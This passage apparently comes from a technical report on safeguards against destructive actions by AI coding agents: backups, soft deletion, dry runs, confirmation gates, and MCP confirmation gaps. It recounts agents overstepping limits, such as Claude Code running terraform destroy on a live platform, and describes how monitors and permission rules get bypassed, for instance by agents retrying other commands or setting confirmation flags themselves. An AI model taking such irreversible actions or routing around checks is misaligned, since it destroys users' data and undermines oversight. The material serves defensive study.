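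After the PocketOS incident, Railway added the 48-hour delay to the API, as Railway's *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026) announced on 1 May. According to Abdelwahab, Railway also delayed deleting the backups. Crane noticed the loss within minutes, so the new delay would have left him nearly two days to cancel the deletion.

### Backups in the same failure domain

Crane objected that Railway's volume backups were really snapshots, because a backup has to survive whatever destroys the original. Railway's *Backups* includes the caveat that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. The customer tlonny, who often wiped test volumes, had also raised this risk on Railway's forum in *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*, fearing they might one day wipe the production volume by mistake.

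Two copies can share a failure domain even when they are far apart. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024) describes how Google Cloud deleted the infrastructure of UniSuper, an Australian retirement fund with 615,000 members. Replication between regions didn't stop the deletion, but UniSuper still had its data because it also kept a backup with another company.

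The new 48-hour delay on Railway covers only the deletion of a volume. Other actions that destroy the same data have different remedies:

| Action | 48-hour delay | Volume backups, if the user set them up | Copy stored elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the volume | Applies | Recoverable until the delay ends | Survives |
| Wipe the volume | Doesn't apply | Deleted with the data | Survives |
| Delete rows or tables inside the database | Doesn't apply | Survive | Survives |

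Several customers discovered the difference too late. muckenhammer-create (2026), in *Production Data Loss*, had replaced a production volume on 7 May, a week after the change, and was told that a deleted volume would have a restoration link but a wiped one could not be recovered. In docrocket-mad's *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a command had removed all the tables from a database without touching the volume. The customer asked Railway to check the disaster backups that Abdelwahab had described, but was told that those safeguards are for the loss of a volume and that this volume was intact.

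In *Accidental prisma migrate reset on production DB*, jersonch1 (2026) asked about a database that a reset command had emptied, and Railway's support bot replied that Railway keeps no hidden snapshots or backups. This contradicts Abdelwahab's account, and the bot may be wrong. Either way, customers can't sensibly rely on a copy they can't see or test.

The Railway guide to Postgres, a widely used database, recommends exporting the database regularly and storing the exports offsite, because only offsite exports survive if someone deletes the volume or the project. But its worked example creates the storage for these exports inside the same project. A team that wants its exports to survive the loss of the project should use the guide's other suggestion, a store outside Railway, and keep that store's credentials away from the agent.

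### Whether a `deleted_at` column is worth the trouble

In *Soft deletion probably isn't worth it*, Brandur, a software engineer who has worked at Heroku and Stripe, argues against putting a `deleted_at` column in every table. Every query must include a condition that excludes deleted rows, and a query without it shows people data they shouldn't see. Some programming libraries add the condition automatically, but this makes people even more likely to leave it out when they query the database by hand.

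The column also weakens the rules that the database enforces. A foreign key requires that a row refer only to another row that exists, so it normally stops anyone from deleting a customer who still has invoices. Soft deletion keeps the customer's row, so the database accepts the change, and live invoices remain for a customer that the application treats as deleted.

thoughtbot's *The hard truth about soft deletion* points out that uniqueness rules have to ignore deleted rows. Restoring a row can then cause a conflict. Suppose report names must be unique, and Jon adds a new "Spring audit" on day 3 because he can't find the old one. When the administrator tries to restore the old row on day 22, the database rejects the change until someone renames one of the two.

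Soft-deleted rows may also contain personal data that the organisation has a legal duty to erase, so someone has to write a purge job. The job must remove related rows from every table together. Brandur's version covered 30 tables in a single query. If a programmer adds another table and forgets to update the query, the purge may not fail until the first affected rows reach the end of their retention period, perhaps a year later.

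His last argument is that people hardly ever undelete anything. In more than ten years at three companies that used soft deletion, he knew of no case, though a former Stripe colleague later told him of a few. A deletion usually has effects outside the database, such as shutting down servers or removing files, and clearing the column that marks a row as deleted doesn't reverse them. When important Heroku customers deleted applications by accident, the engineers created a new application and copied the data across rather than try an undelete that nobody had ever practised.

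A case from July 2026 supports his point about practice. *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (2026) describes a Railway user who deleted a development database by mistake and noticed within the 48-hour retention period. The user tried to attach the volume to another service, but Railway freezes volumes that are waiting for deletion. A link that Railway had emailed to the workspace's administrators would have restored the volume, but the user learned this only after the data was gone.

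Brandur proposes moving each deleted row to a separate table, which stores its values as structured text. The stored copy is in effect a before-image that the database saves at deletion. Live queries no longer need an extra condition, foreign keys work again, and one short command can purge everything older than a year, but restoring a row takes some manual work. In a later post, Brandur reports having moved almost all of his company's tables away from `deleted_at`, keeping it on a couple where old records help with debugging.

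That exception suggests one reply to his argument, which is that a deleted row can help someone work out what went wrong even if nobody restores it. Brandur's former employers used such rows for support requests and for finding bugs. Another reply is that his experience comes from deletions by people using finished products. An agent with a shell or a token can delete far more in one step, and its user may not have wanted any of it. There is no good count of how often teams undelete after an agent's mistake, but the Railway cases suggest that such requests are not rare.

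His objections are much stronger against the column than against soft deletion itself. Holding a deleted volume for 48 hours doesn't add conditions to queries or break foreign keys. For rows, the separate table gives a team most of the benefit with fewer complications. Thoughtbot suggests that reliable backups may be enough, which is reasonable if they are frequent and the agent can't reach them.

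### Cascades and early purges

A cascade is a rule that deletes dependent items along with the item they belong to, as Railway's API call did with the backups. In a database with soft deletion, a cascade can delete live data weeks after the original mistake. Suppose each report belongs to a client, and an agent soft-deletes one client by mistake. The client's reports stay live, and people keep using them. On day 30 the purge permanently removes the client's row, and the cascade removes the live report rows with it, even though they never had a retention period of their own. A purge job should stop and report an error when it finds live rows that depend on a soft-deleted one.

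An agent with permission to purge can also end a retention period early. It can empty the trash, delete old versions by number or send a `DELETE` command for rows that are already hidden. If it can write to `deleted_at`, it can backdate the value by a year so that the next nightly purge removes the row. An agent might do any of this without bad intent if it runs out of disk space, because the data already looks deleted.

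Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* includes calls for deleting both volumes and backups, so a token that permits both can destroy the original and the copy in two steps. It is safer for the database to set the deletion time itself and for a separate account, whose credentials the agent can't reach, to run the purge. Railway's lack of an early purge inconvenienced the user who had hit a storage limit, but it also prevents an agent with that user's token from shortening the 48-hour retention period.

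## Dry runs and staged previews

Logs, snapshots and retention periods help people recover after an agent has done damage. A dry run reports what a command would do without doing it, so someone can catch a mistake before anything changes. The term means different things in different tools. Some compute the expected changes from a record of the environment. Others send the request to the real server, which checks it but doesn't save the result. A team can also actually run the command on a copy, or in a database transaction that it later cancels, and compare the state before and after. Each of these methods misses mistakes that another would catch.

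### Computing a plan from recorded state

HashiCorp's program Terraform sets up servers, databases and other cloud infrastructure. A team describes what it wants in configuration files, and Terraform uses a state file to list the objects it manages. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, the plan command reads those objects' current settings, compares them with the configuration, and lists the changes that would make the two match.

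Previews work well for showing consequences of a configuration that a person might not expect. In an example from HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan*, changing one input makes Terraform delete an object and create another, because it can't update that object in place. The plan marks the replacement and ends with a count of one to add, none to change and one to destroy. If the object were a database, applying the plan could delete its data, so someone would want to read that line first.

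A Terraform plan depends on the state file. If the file is missing, Terraform plans to create everything in the configuration, even if all of it already exists. Users can skip the step that reads the current settings, which saves time but may make the plan incomplete or wrong. Some values, such as a new server's identifier, appear only as "known after apply". A plan also can't guarantee that the cloud provider will accept each change, so a missing permission or an exhausted quota may stop the real run partway through.

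### Checking a request without saving it

Kubernetes runs programs across a cluster of machines, and its users change the cluster by sending requests to a central server. The Kubernetes documentation describes a dry-run mode in which a request goes through every stage except storage. The server fills in default values, merges the change with the existing object, and runs the admission controllers, which check or adjust incoming requests. It then returns the object it would have stored.

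Because the real server runs the checks, the result doesn't depend on a separate record that may be out of date. *KEP-576* (2018), the design proposal for dry runs in Kubernetes, specifies that a dry run fails if it tries to create an object that already exists or update one that doesn't.

In a dry run, the server handles one object per request and saves nothing, so it can't test a later request against the result of an earlier one. If an agent previews creating two objects with the same name, both requests pass, although the second would fail in a real run. If it previews creating an object and then updating it, the update fails, although it would work in a real run. The server also generates some values, such as identifiers and times, anew for each request, so the real ones will differ from the preview. Because the object is never stored, the preview also can't show whether a program the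 object defines would start.

The command-line client has a weaker mode that prints the object instead of sending it. When the proposal was written, a plain `--dry-run` flag selected this mode. An agent that reports a successful dry run may therefore have checked very little.

### Running the command where it can be undone

PostgreSQL's `EXPLAIN` command shows how the database would carry out a statement and estimates how many rows are involved. Adding `ANALYZE` gives the actual number because it runs the statement. PostgreSQL's documentation warns about this and recommends opening a transaction first and rolling it back afterwards. An agent that assumes `EXPLAIN ANALYZE` is harmless and runs it on a `DELETE` without such a transaction will delete the rows.

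Inside the transaction, the deletion sets off the same cascades and triggers as a real one, and the agent can query the tables to see what is left. Rolling back restores the rows, but PostgreSQL doesn't reverse other side effects, such as a message that a trigger sent to another system. The preview may also miss an error, because some databases postpone certain checks until the transaction commits.

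For files, the equivalent is to run the command on a copy or in a staging area such as YoloFS. A program then compares the files before and after. This shows the command's effects even if nobody understands the command, provided the copy is close enough to the original. A script may behave differently on a copy that has different permissions or settings, or less data.

| Method | What it can show | What it can miss |
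|---|---|---|
| Plan from recorded state (Terraform) | Creations, changes, replacements and deletions that follow from the configuration | Objects missing from the record, values not yet known, errors during the real run |
| Validation without saving (Kubernetes) | Invalid requests, conflicts with existing objects, defaults and adjustments | How requests affect each other, generated values, anything that happens after storage |
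| Trial run with comparison (copy, staging area or transaction) | Actual effects on the files or rows it covers, including hidden ones | Effects elsewhere, and differences between the trial environment and the real one |

### The 120 reports in each kind of preview

The `mv` command has no dry-run option, so the harness in the running example might print the loop's commands instead of running them. A reviewer would see 120 lines like `mv report-017.pdf archive`, and they would look right, because the text is the same whether or not the `archive` folder exists.

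A planner that worked like Terraform would list one folder to create and 120 files to move into it. It would calculate the moves as if the folder had been created, so the preview would show a full archive.

Validation without saving might reveal the problem, depending on why the folder creation fails. A check can report that the agent lacks permission, but it may miss that the disk has no room for another folder because it stops before writing anything. Checking the moves wouldn't help because nothing named "archive" exists during any of the 120 checks, so none of them finds a file it would overwrite.

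A trial run of the whole script gives a much clearer warning. Comparing the file names before and after shows 120 files gone and one new file, "archive", where the reviewer expected a folder of 120 reports. The total size has dropped from 480 MB to 4 MB. A harness could detect this without a reviewer. Moving files shouldn't destroy their contents, so the harness can compute a checksum for every report beforehand and stop if any checksum is missing afterwards. Here, assuming all the reports differ, 119 would be missing.

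The trial has to reproduce the failed folder creation, though. If the agent could create folders in the copy, all 120 reports would arrive safely in the trial, but the real run would still destroy 119 of them.

The other two steps are harder to judge from a preview. A transaction would show 120 deleted rows, as the team expects, and only someone who knew that the reports were gone would see a problem. The reviewer would read in the draft email that the archive is complete, and would need the file comparison to see that this is false. The harness should therefore present all the previews together.

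### Between the preview and the real run

A preview describes the state at the time it ran. If a colleague deletes the "archive" folder after a successful trial, the same 120 moves will overwrite each other in the real run. An agent could also change the command after the preview, for example by rewriting the loop with the destination "archive" instead of "archive/".

By default, Terraform's plan command only displays a plan. HashiCorp calls this a speculative plan and warns that other changes to the system before the plan is carried out may alter the final effect. A user can instead save the plan to a file and apply that file later. Terraform then makes only the listed changes, so the agent can't substitute others.

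The saved file also identifies the state it was based on. In the forum thread *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, apparentlymart explained that each version of the state has two tracking fields. The lineage is an identifier that Terraform chooses when it first creates a state and keeps for all later versions. The serial is a number that goes up with each new version. Terraform copies both into the saved plan and, before applying it, compares them with the latest state to check whether the plan is out of date.

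Suppose Jon saves a plan when the serial is 41. Mara then applies a change, which raises the serial to 42. When Jon tries to apply his plan, Terraform rejects it as stale. Terraform also rejects the plan if someone has replaced the state file with one from another project, because the lineage differs.

The check may reject a plan that is still fine, because Mara's change may be unrelated to Jon's. Terraform can't directly compare the old plan with a new one, so a reply in *Showing what has changed on stale plan* suggests printing both and comparing the text. More seriously, the check covers only the state file. If Mara changes a server through the cloud provider's website, the serial stays at 41 and Jon's plan passes.

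Kubernetes offers a similar check for single objects. Each object has a version number, and a client replacing an object sends the number it last read. If the object has changed since then, the server rejects the request. An agent can therefore read an object, do a dry run of the replacement, and send the real request with the same number.

Ordinary files have no such number, but a harness can save the exact command it previewed, along with checksums of the files involved and whether "archive" was a folder. Just before the real run, it checks that all of these still match. This leaves less time for a colleague to change something unnoticed, but the harness would still miss a change made between the check and the first move.

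Another option is to keep the result of the trial instead of repeating the command. When a user commits a YoloFS session, the filesystem applies the changes that the user reviewed. In a database, the team can inspect a transaction and then commit it, but the database locks the affected rows until then, so a long review may leave other programs waiting.

### The DataTalks.Club deletion of February 2026

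Alexey Grigorev founded DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses in data engineering and machine learning. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, he describes how Claude Code deleted the infrastructure behind the course platform, along with two and a half years of students' submissions.

On the evening of 26 February, Grigorev was moving another project's website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. He wanted to add it to the Terraform configuration that already ran the course platform, which would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Claude Code advised him to keep the two separate, but he decided not to.

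Grigorev was using a new laptop, and the Terraform state file was still on his old computer, so Terraform planned to create the whole infrastructure again. In an interview for Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he recalls that the plan listed about a hundred objects when he expected five or six. He was running Claude Code in a mode that skips permission requests, so it began applying the plan while he was still taking in the number. He stopped it, but it had already created some duplicates.

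Grigorev asked the agent to find the duplicates with AWS's command-line tool and delete only those. In the interview, he adds that he told it not to touch production and to show him the list first. While it worked, he fetched the old Terraform folder, including the state file, and pointed the agent to the archive so it could compare the two sets of objects. He didn't notice that the agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the one for the live platform.

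The agent then proposed running `terraform destroy` as a simpler alternative to deleting the objects one by one. Grigorev thought that sounded logical and let it go ahead. The command deleted the database, the network, the load balancers and the servers. The automated database snapshots also disappeared from his account.

AWS still had a snapshot that Grigorev couldn't see. He upgraded to a more expensive support plan, and AWS restored the snapshot about 24 hours after the deletion. One table alone contained 1,943,200 rows.

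Running `terraform destroy` became dangerous when the agent unpacked the archive containing the correct state file. Before that, the command would have deleted objects from the new state and left the live platform alone. Fortune (2026) attributes the deletion to the setup mistake on the new laptop, which started the trouble, but the missing state file had caused only duplicates.

### What a reviewed plan would have shown

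The first plan included a hundred new objects, which made no sense for a small website. Grigorev noticed the problem, but the agent acted before he could.

The destroy operation could also have had a preview. According to HashiCorp's *terraform destroy command*, `terraform plan -destroy` lists what `terraform destroy` would delete, without deleting anything. After the state files were swapped, that list would have included the live database and its network.

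The preview might not have looked alarming at first, because the duplicates came from the same configuration as the live platform and would have shared many of its names. The number of objects would have been a better clue, since the agent had already deleted many of the duplicates and only a few should have been left. Grigorev could have confirmed which objects were listed by comparing their AWS-assigned identifiers with those of the live platform.

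A plan saved before the swap would have offered stronger protection. It would have listed only the duplicates, and Terraform would have refused to apply it once the old state file was in place, because the new laptop's state presumably had its own lineage. `terraform destroy` lacks this protection because it doesn't accept a saved plan. It makes a new plan from the current state and normally requires approval, but Grigorev's timeline refers to an "auto-approve command", which skips that step.

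Even a careful reviewer could easily have missed that the snapshots would be deleted. GitLab's *Turn off delete_automated_backups on RDS instances* points out that, by default, Terraform's setting for AWS databases deletes automated backups along with the database. AWS created those backups itself, so the plan wouldn't have listed them separately. The only sign would have been one of the many settings that describe the database. According to AWS's instructions, a person deleting a database through its website can retain the backups but has to select that option at the time.

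Grigorev takes responsibility for the deletion and no longer lets agents run Terraform commands. He generates a plan, reads it and applies it himself. Almost all the details of the incident come from him, but his written account and later interview agree on the main events, and he had little to gain from a story that makes him look careless.

### Eleven commands with hidden effects

Terraform can list the deletions it plans to make, and Grigorev could have learned a lot from that list. Build scripts and compiled programs usually can't produce one, and their names may not indicate what they do. Zhong and colleagues tested whether an agent could catch harm from such programs if it saw their effects after a trial run.

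The researchers prepared 11 small projects and gave the agent a routine task in each, such as formatting the code or running a migration. The command for each task also did damage. For example, one formatter deleted documentation, and one packaging command deleted the source code. They varied how hard the command was to inspect, from a single readable script to a compiled program without source code.

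The researchers ran the tasks with Claude Code alone and with Claude Code on YoloFS. In the YoloFS runs, the agent received a summary of created, changed and deleted files after each command and could return to an earlier snapshot. They didn't tell the agent to look for damage.

| How the command hid its effects | Tasks | Agent undid the damage | Agent accepted the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One readable script | 3 | 2 | 1 |
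| A build file that calls another script | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| A chain of three or more steps | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| A compiled program without source code | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Without YoloFS, Claude Code prevented the damage in only one task, where it decompiled the program and asked the user before continuing. It failed even when the harmful lines were in a short script it could have read. With YoloFS, it undid the damage in 8 of the 11 tasks. Hiding the effects more thoroughly made no obvious difference, which makes sense because the summary lists a deleted file the same way regardless of what deleted it. In one of the compiled cases, the agent saw that a code checker had deleted two files, thought this unusual for such a tool, and went back to the earlier snapshot.

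In the other three tasks, the agent saw the changes and accepted them. A deployment script copied the source code to a staging folder and deleted the original, which the agent took for normal deployment behaviour. An installer reset two configuration files, and a repair tool overwrote two others. All of these changes could plausibly have been part of the task, so recognizing the problem would have required knowing that the project still needed the old files.

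A user could still have rejected these changes before the commit. The experiment doesn't show how often users would, because an automated driver took the user's place. A user who asked for a deployment may well accept the same explanation that the agent accepted.

Zhong and colleagues kept the projects small, at 10 to 41 lines of code, to make unexpected effects easier to detect. Two deleted files are easy to notice in a project of that size but could easily be missed among the thousands of files that a large build creates. All 11 commands were harmful, so these tasks also can't show how often an agent would undo a legitimate change by mistake. Claude Code on YoloFS succeeded in 99% of a separate set of 112 harmless tasks, which suggests that false alarms are rare, at least for single operations such as copying or deleting a file.

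### Time, copies and missing dry-run modes

A trial run takes about as long as the real command. If the team discards the result and runs the command again, the job takes about twice as long, and someone also has to read the comparison. The extra time matters little for 120 file moves but a lot for a migration that runs all night.

The trial also needs a copy to run on. Copying the 480 MB of reports takes seconds, but copying a live system takes longer, and the copy costs money to keep. After the deletion, Grigorev set up a nightly job that restores a new database from the latest backup, which takes 20 to 30 minutes. The job runs a simple query to check that the copy works, then stops the database so he pays only for its storage. He built this to test his backups, but a team could also try out a risky command on such a copy, though by evening it would lack most of the day's changes.

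Many tools, including `mv` and `rm`, have no dry-run mode. For files, the harness can supply its own staging area. For a remote service, the team may need a test account, if the provider offers one.

Adding a dry-run mode to a tool takes work because every extension has to support it. The Kubernetes server accepts a dry run only if all the admission controllers involved have declared that they won't cause side effects in that mode, and otherwise rejects the request (Kubernetes, 2019). This is the safe choice, but one controller without this declaration can prevent previews for a whole class of objects.

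Kubernetes requires the same permission for a dry run as for the real request, so an administrator can't use Kubernetes permissions to let an agent preview a deletion without also letting it delete the object.

### Outward effects and unsaved old values

Like staging in YoloFS, a trial run on copied files doesn't prevent external effects such as the email. The harness can block network access during the trial, but a script that needs to download a package will then fail early, and the preview won't include its later steps. A mock mail server that accepts messages without delivering them gives a fuller preview, but someone has to build it and keep it consistent with the real one.

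A preview also doesn't save a before-image unless someone arranges for it. If the reviewer overlooks the 120 missing files and approves the moves, the comparison will show which reports disappeared but won't contain them. The trial copy won't have them either, because the loop overwrote the same 119 reports there. To preserve them, the harness has to take a snapshot before the trial and keep it after the real run.

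Terraform's saved plans contain old values, including the state recorded before the change. These values are settings, such as a database's name and size, not the rows stored in it. Grigorev could have used a saved plan to rebuild an empty database with the right settings, but he would still have needed the AWS snapshot to recover the 1,943,200 rows. The plan file also stores passwords and other secrets as plain text, even those that Terraform hides on screen, so a team that keeps old plans for repairs has to protect them like credentials.

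## Confirmation gates and allowlists for destructive commands

A preview can prevent damage only if the real command waits while someone reads it. A confirmation gate makes an action wait until someone other than the model approves it. An allowlist names the actions that may go ahead without approval, and the harness blocks everything else or refers it to a person. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 production agent systems as of April 2026 and found that 15 ask for approval while the agent runs.

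### Deny, allow or ask

For each action, a gate can deny it, allow it or ask. If several rules match, the cautious policy is to apply the strictest, so that a broad "allow" can't override a narrow "deny". If no rule matches, the gate asks. Suppose the team in the running example had set four rules: allow reading, allow moves inside the reports folder, ask before deleting database rows, and never delete a snapshot. The agent's actions would then go as follows:

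| Action | Matching rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| List the reports | Allow reading | Runs |
| Move report 17 to "archive" | Allow moves in this folder | Runs |
| Delete the 120 rows | Ask before deleting rows | Waits for Jon |
| Delete last night's snapshot | Never delete a snapshot | Blocked |
| Email the team | None | Waits for Jon |

These rules look sensible, yet they let through the step that destroys the reports.

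Some harnesses replace the human approver with a second model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one that immediately runs read-only tools and edits the agent makes inside the project with its file tools. A classifier model allows or blocks every other action, including shell commands. A blocked agent looks for another way to do the task, but after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the harness stops it and asks the user.

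Anthropic instructs the classifier to judge what an action really does and whether the user authorised it. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, so that they can't lead the classifier to approve an action it should block, and tool outputs, which may contain hostile instructions. In a case like the 120 reports, the classifier would therefore receive the command to create a folder and the moves into it, but not the error message in between.

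### Three places to enforce the decision

| Place | What it can check | What it can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | The tool, its arguments and the text of a shell command | What a program does once it is running |
| Tool server or remote service | The exact operation on its own data | Whether the harness has already asked a person |
| Operating system | Every file access, whichever program makes it | The purpose of the access, and its effects on remote services |

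Most gates are in the harness. Zhong and colleagues compared six harnesses and found that the number of default rules for shell commands ranged from zero in Cursor to about 150 in Claude Code. The 122 rules in VS Code Copilot take up 5,600 lines of code.

A remote service can block a destructive command even when the harness has no gate, because the service controls what each access token permits. In the PocketOS deletion, the service would have rejected the call if the token had been limited to managing web domains.

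The operating system can enforce a sandbox around every program the agent starts. But in 41 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, the sandbox was unsuited to the task. Some sandboxes blocked test suites and builds that needed files outside them. Even a working sandbox doesn't protect the files inside it. Several harnesses offer to rerun a failed command without the sandbox, and users who see this offer often enough turn the sandbox off.

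### What a gate adds to repair information

While an action waits for approval, the old state is still in place, which is better than having a copy of it. That protection ends when someone approves the action. If Jon approves the deletion of the 120 rows, the gate has saved none of their values. The harness can take a snapshot or export the rows during the wait, but somebody has to build that step.

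A confirmation gate leaves a record of who approved what, which helps with diagnosis. The record needs the exact call, the text the approver saw, the answer and the time. It should also include refusals, since an agent that tries a different route after a refusal may cause damage that is hard to explain without knowing about the refusal. The team can then tell whether the agent acted without asking, the approver accepted an accurate description, or the approver accepted a misleading one, each of which needs a different repair.

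If Jon answered "yes, and don't ask again" at the first of 120 moves, he approved that move individually and a standing permission covered the other 119. The log should record this difference, or it will look as though he considered all 120.

### Rules on text, paths and effects

A text-based rule checks a command against a pattern before the command runs. This is fast and needs no operating system support, but a command's text doesn't reliably show its effect. Different commands can do the same thing, so a denylist misses equivalents of the commands it forbids. One program can also do many things depending on its arguments and environment, so an allowlist lets through some harmful uses of the programs it permits. An agent can get around these rules without intending to, because it will ordinarily try another command when one fails.

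A rule on a path applies to every access to a file or folder, whichever command makes it. A rule on an effect applies to a kind of change, such as replacing an existing file. Only the last would have helped with the reports:

| Rule | Move 1 | Move 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Text: ask before any delete command | Runs | Runs, and report 1 is lost |
| Path: allow writes in the reports folder | Runs | Runs, and report 1 is lost |
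| Effect: ask before replacing an existing file | Runs | Waits, with report 1 still intact under the name "archive" |

Asking Jon to confirm every move wouldn't have helped much, because each prompt would show the same ordinary-looking command that a dry run would print. A prompt from the effect rule could show that the move will replace a 4 MB file, and Jon would probably stop there.

Effect rules can require confirmation too often, because builds and code formatters replace files all the time. A narrower rule would require it only when the old contents aren't saved elsewhere, such as in a snapshot or a Git commit. To apply this rule, the gate must be able to check what the team's other safeguards have saved.

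Text rules are also awkward to use because they can be too broad or too narrow. Zhong and colleagues asked Codex to replace one word in a file. Codex wrapped the edit in a script with error handling and a check of the result, and offered to stop asking for approval of any in-place edit with the same tool. In other cases, the rule it offered matched only the exact script it had just written, which would never come up again.

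### Servers and hosts that each rely on the other

Many agents reach databases, mail and other services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. A server offers the tools. A host, the application or harness the user works in, runs the model and forwards its calls. The specification recommends that a person always be able to deny a call, but it does not require the server or the host to enforce this.

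The host can ask the user for confirmation before it forwards a call. The server can label a tool as destructive with an annotation, or it can use elicitation, which sends a question for the host to put to the user. Elicitation works only if the host supports it, and the specification doesn't specify whether a server that can't ask should refuse or proceed.

In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured both sides from source code. Of the 29,242 GitHub repositories in the official MCP registry, 17,554 were public, active, original projects in Python, TypeScript or JavaScript. From these, they took the 200 with the most stars and 800 others at random. A program extracted 16,711 tools and flagged 1,995 as possibly destructive. Two language models then reviewed the code of 366 flagged tools, with a third settling disagreements, and classified 269 as destructive.

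The flagging program turned out to miss a lot. In 40 repositories where the researchers listed every tool, it had overlooked 83% of the destructive ones, so they added these to their estimate:

| What the server does before a destructive action | Estimated share of tools |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% |
| Labels the tool as destructive but never asks | 20% |
| Requires a confirmation that the model can supply itself | 8.9% |
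| Asks a person, but proceeds if it can't | 0.2% |
| Asks a person, and refuses if it can't | 0.5% |

Together, the first two rows show that an estimated 90% of destructive tools have no confirmation by the server (95% interval 82% to 95%). The split between the rows is much less certain than their sum. Two people checked 60 tools and agreed with the models about the type of confirmation in 58 cases. They were less willing to call a tool destructive, and disagreed with the models on five of the 56 tools they felt sure of, so the models probably counted some reversible actions as destructive.

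The confirmation flag in the third row gives very little protection. In 135 of 160 test runs where the user had asked for one deletion and the server required the flag, the model set it on its first call, before the server had requested it and without asking the user.

The researchers chose 41 popular open-source hosts, 25 of them applications and 16 software kits for building agents. Seven prompt before ordinary MCP calls. Codex CLI uses the annotations to decide whether to prompt, and Qwen Code uses a classifier. The other 32, including all 16 kits, have no approval step unless someone sets one up. AI agents traced these approval paths through the code, and a second agent from another company agreed on all 20 hosts it checked.

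MCP servers and host applications are often set by default to leave confirmation to each other. One server for mapping software skips its own confirmation "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves", but most of the hosts in the sample don't. Yao and colleagues paired each of the 269 destructive tools with each host. In 60.7% of the pairs with the 25 applications, nobody has to approve the call by default. Adding seven closed-source applications, judged from their documentation, lowers this to 47.5%. These percentages count possible pairs and weight each host equally, so they don't measure how many real deletions go unapproved.

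The researchers then calculated what different defaults would do to the pairs with the 25 applications:

| Default | Destructive calls that run unapproved | Destructive calls that the server refuses | Harmless calls that prompt the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| As observed | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every host relays the server's questions | 56.7% | 0% | 35.2% |
| Every host prompts unless the tool is annotated as safe | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
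| Every server refuses unless a person has answered | 0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

Better support for elicitation would change little, because so few servers use it. Prompting unless the server declares a tool read-only or non-destructive would close most of the gap. The remaining gap comes from tools falsely labeled "safe", and it rises to at least 10.6% across all 41 hosts when tools that the program failed to flag are counted. The harmless calls in the last column are to tools that the program flagged by mistake. The share of those calls that trigger a prompt would rise from about a third to more than four-fifths, and the benefit would depend on whether people still read the prompts.

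### How people answer prompts

An earlier Anthropic article reported that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97% in August. A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most prompts are for routine commands that a careful reader would also approve. A more telling comparison is that users reject 39% of the whole plans Claude Code presents for approval.

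Anthropic also reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the software replaced one prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, which may have made them less careful. Anthropic was also making the case for its own product, so an independent replication would be useful.

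Many users no longer answer permission prompts. According to the same article, a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and about half of active command-line users have written rules that allow some shell commands without a prompt. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an Anthropic study which found that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and that experienced users grant even more freedom. Wang and colleagues point out that each "always allow" expands what the agent may do, and that nothing later reduces it.

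In 80 of the 290 reports, the user had let the agent's actions through without review. One Cursor user turned off delete protection so that the agent could clear up some duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. When users did see a prompt, it could be uninformative. For example, a user who approves a short command that runs a setup script also approves whatever the script contains.

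Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. One interviewee objected that a tool meant to save time loses its point if "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

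Among the volunteers, 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain privileges, 69.2% said they are less likely to approve a deletion than other requests, and 23.4% said they would never approve one. One interviewee asks the agent for its reason for a deletion and, if the reason is good, prefers to do the deletion personally. These habits are self-reported, and people tend to overrate their own care. A third of the volunteers admitted that they had become less careful over time.

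People may make better permission decisions in advance, when they have time to think. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or denied every action. For the second group, a model allowed eight actions and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven that overreached. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private data.

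| Design | Prompts per person | Overreaching actions blocked | People who, when asked, approved deleting an old timesheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about every action | 18.0 | 60% | 12 of 34 |
| A model chooses what to ask | 10.0 | 54% | 16 of 44 |
| The user's own rules | 10.9 | 40% | 17 of 29 |

The people who wrote their own rules were the least protected. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, including 29 of the 35 on deletion, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, a person had approved 133 when asked, and "allow" rules had let through the other 15. The rules also did not reliably save time once Yan included the time spent setting them.

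The experiment compares three complete designs, so it can't show why people with rules approved more. Their difference from the model-reviewed group was also no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons, some participants joined the third group without random assignment, and nobody's real timesheet was at risk. The experiment still gives good reason to doubt that writing a policy makes people stricter, particularly when the policy says "ask". For the few who chose "never", the software blocked those actions without asking them again.

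### Approval tied to a displayed effect

In online payments, a customer's approval could similarly be misused to pay someone else. European rules therefore require the approval code for a remote payment to be linked to the amount and the payee. The customer must be shown both, and changing either invalidates the code.

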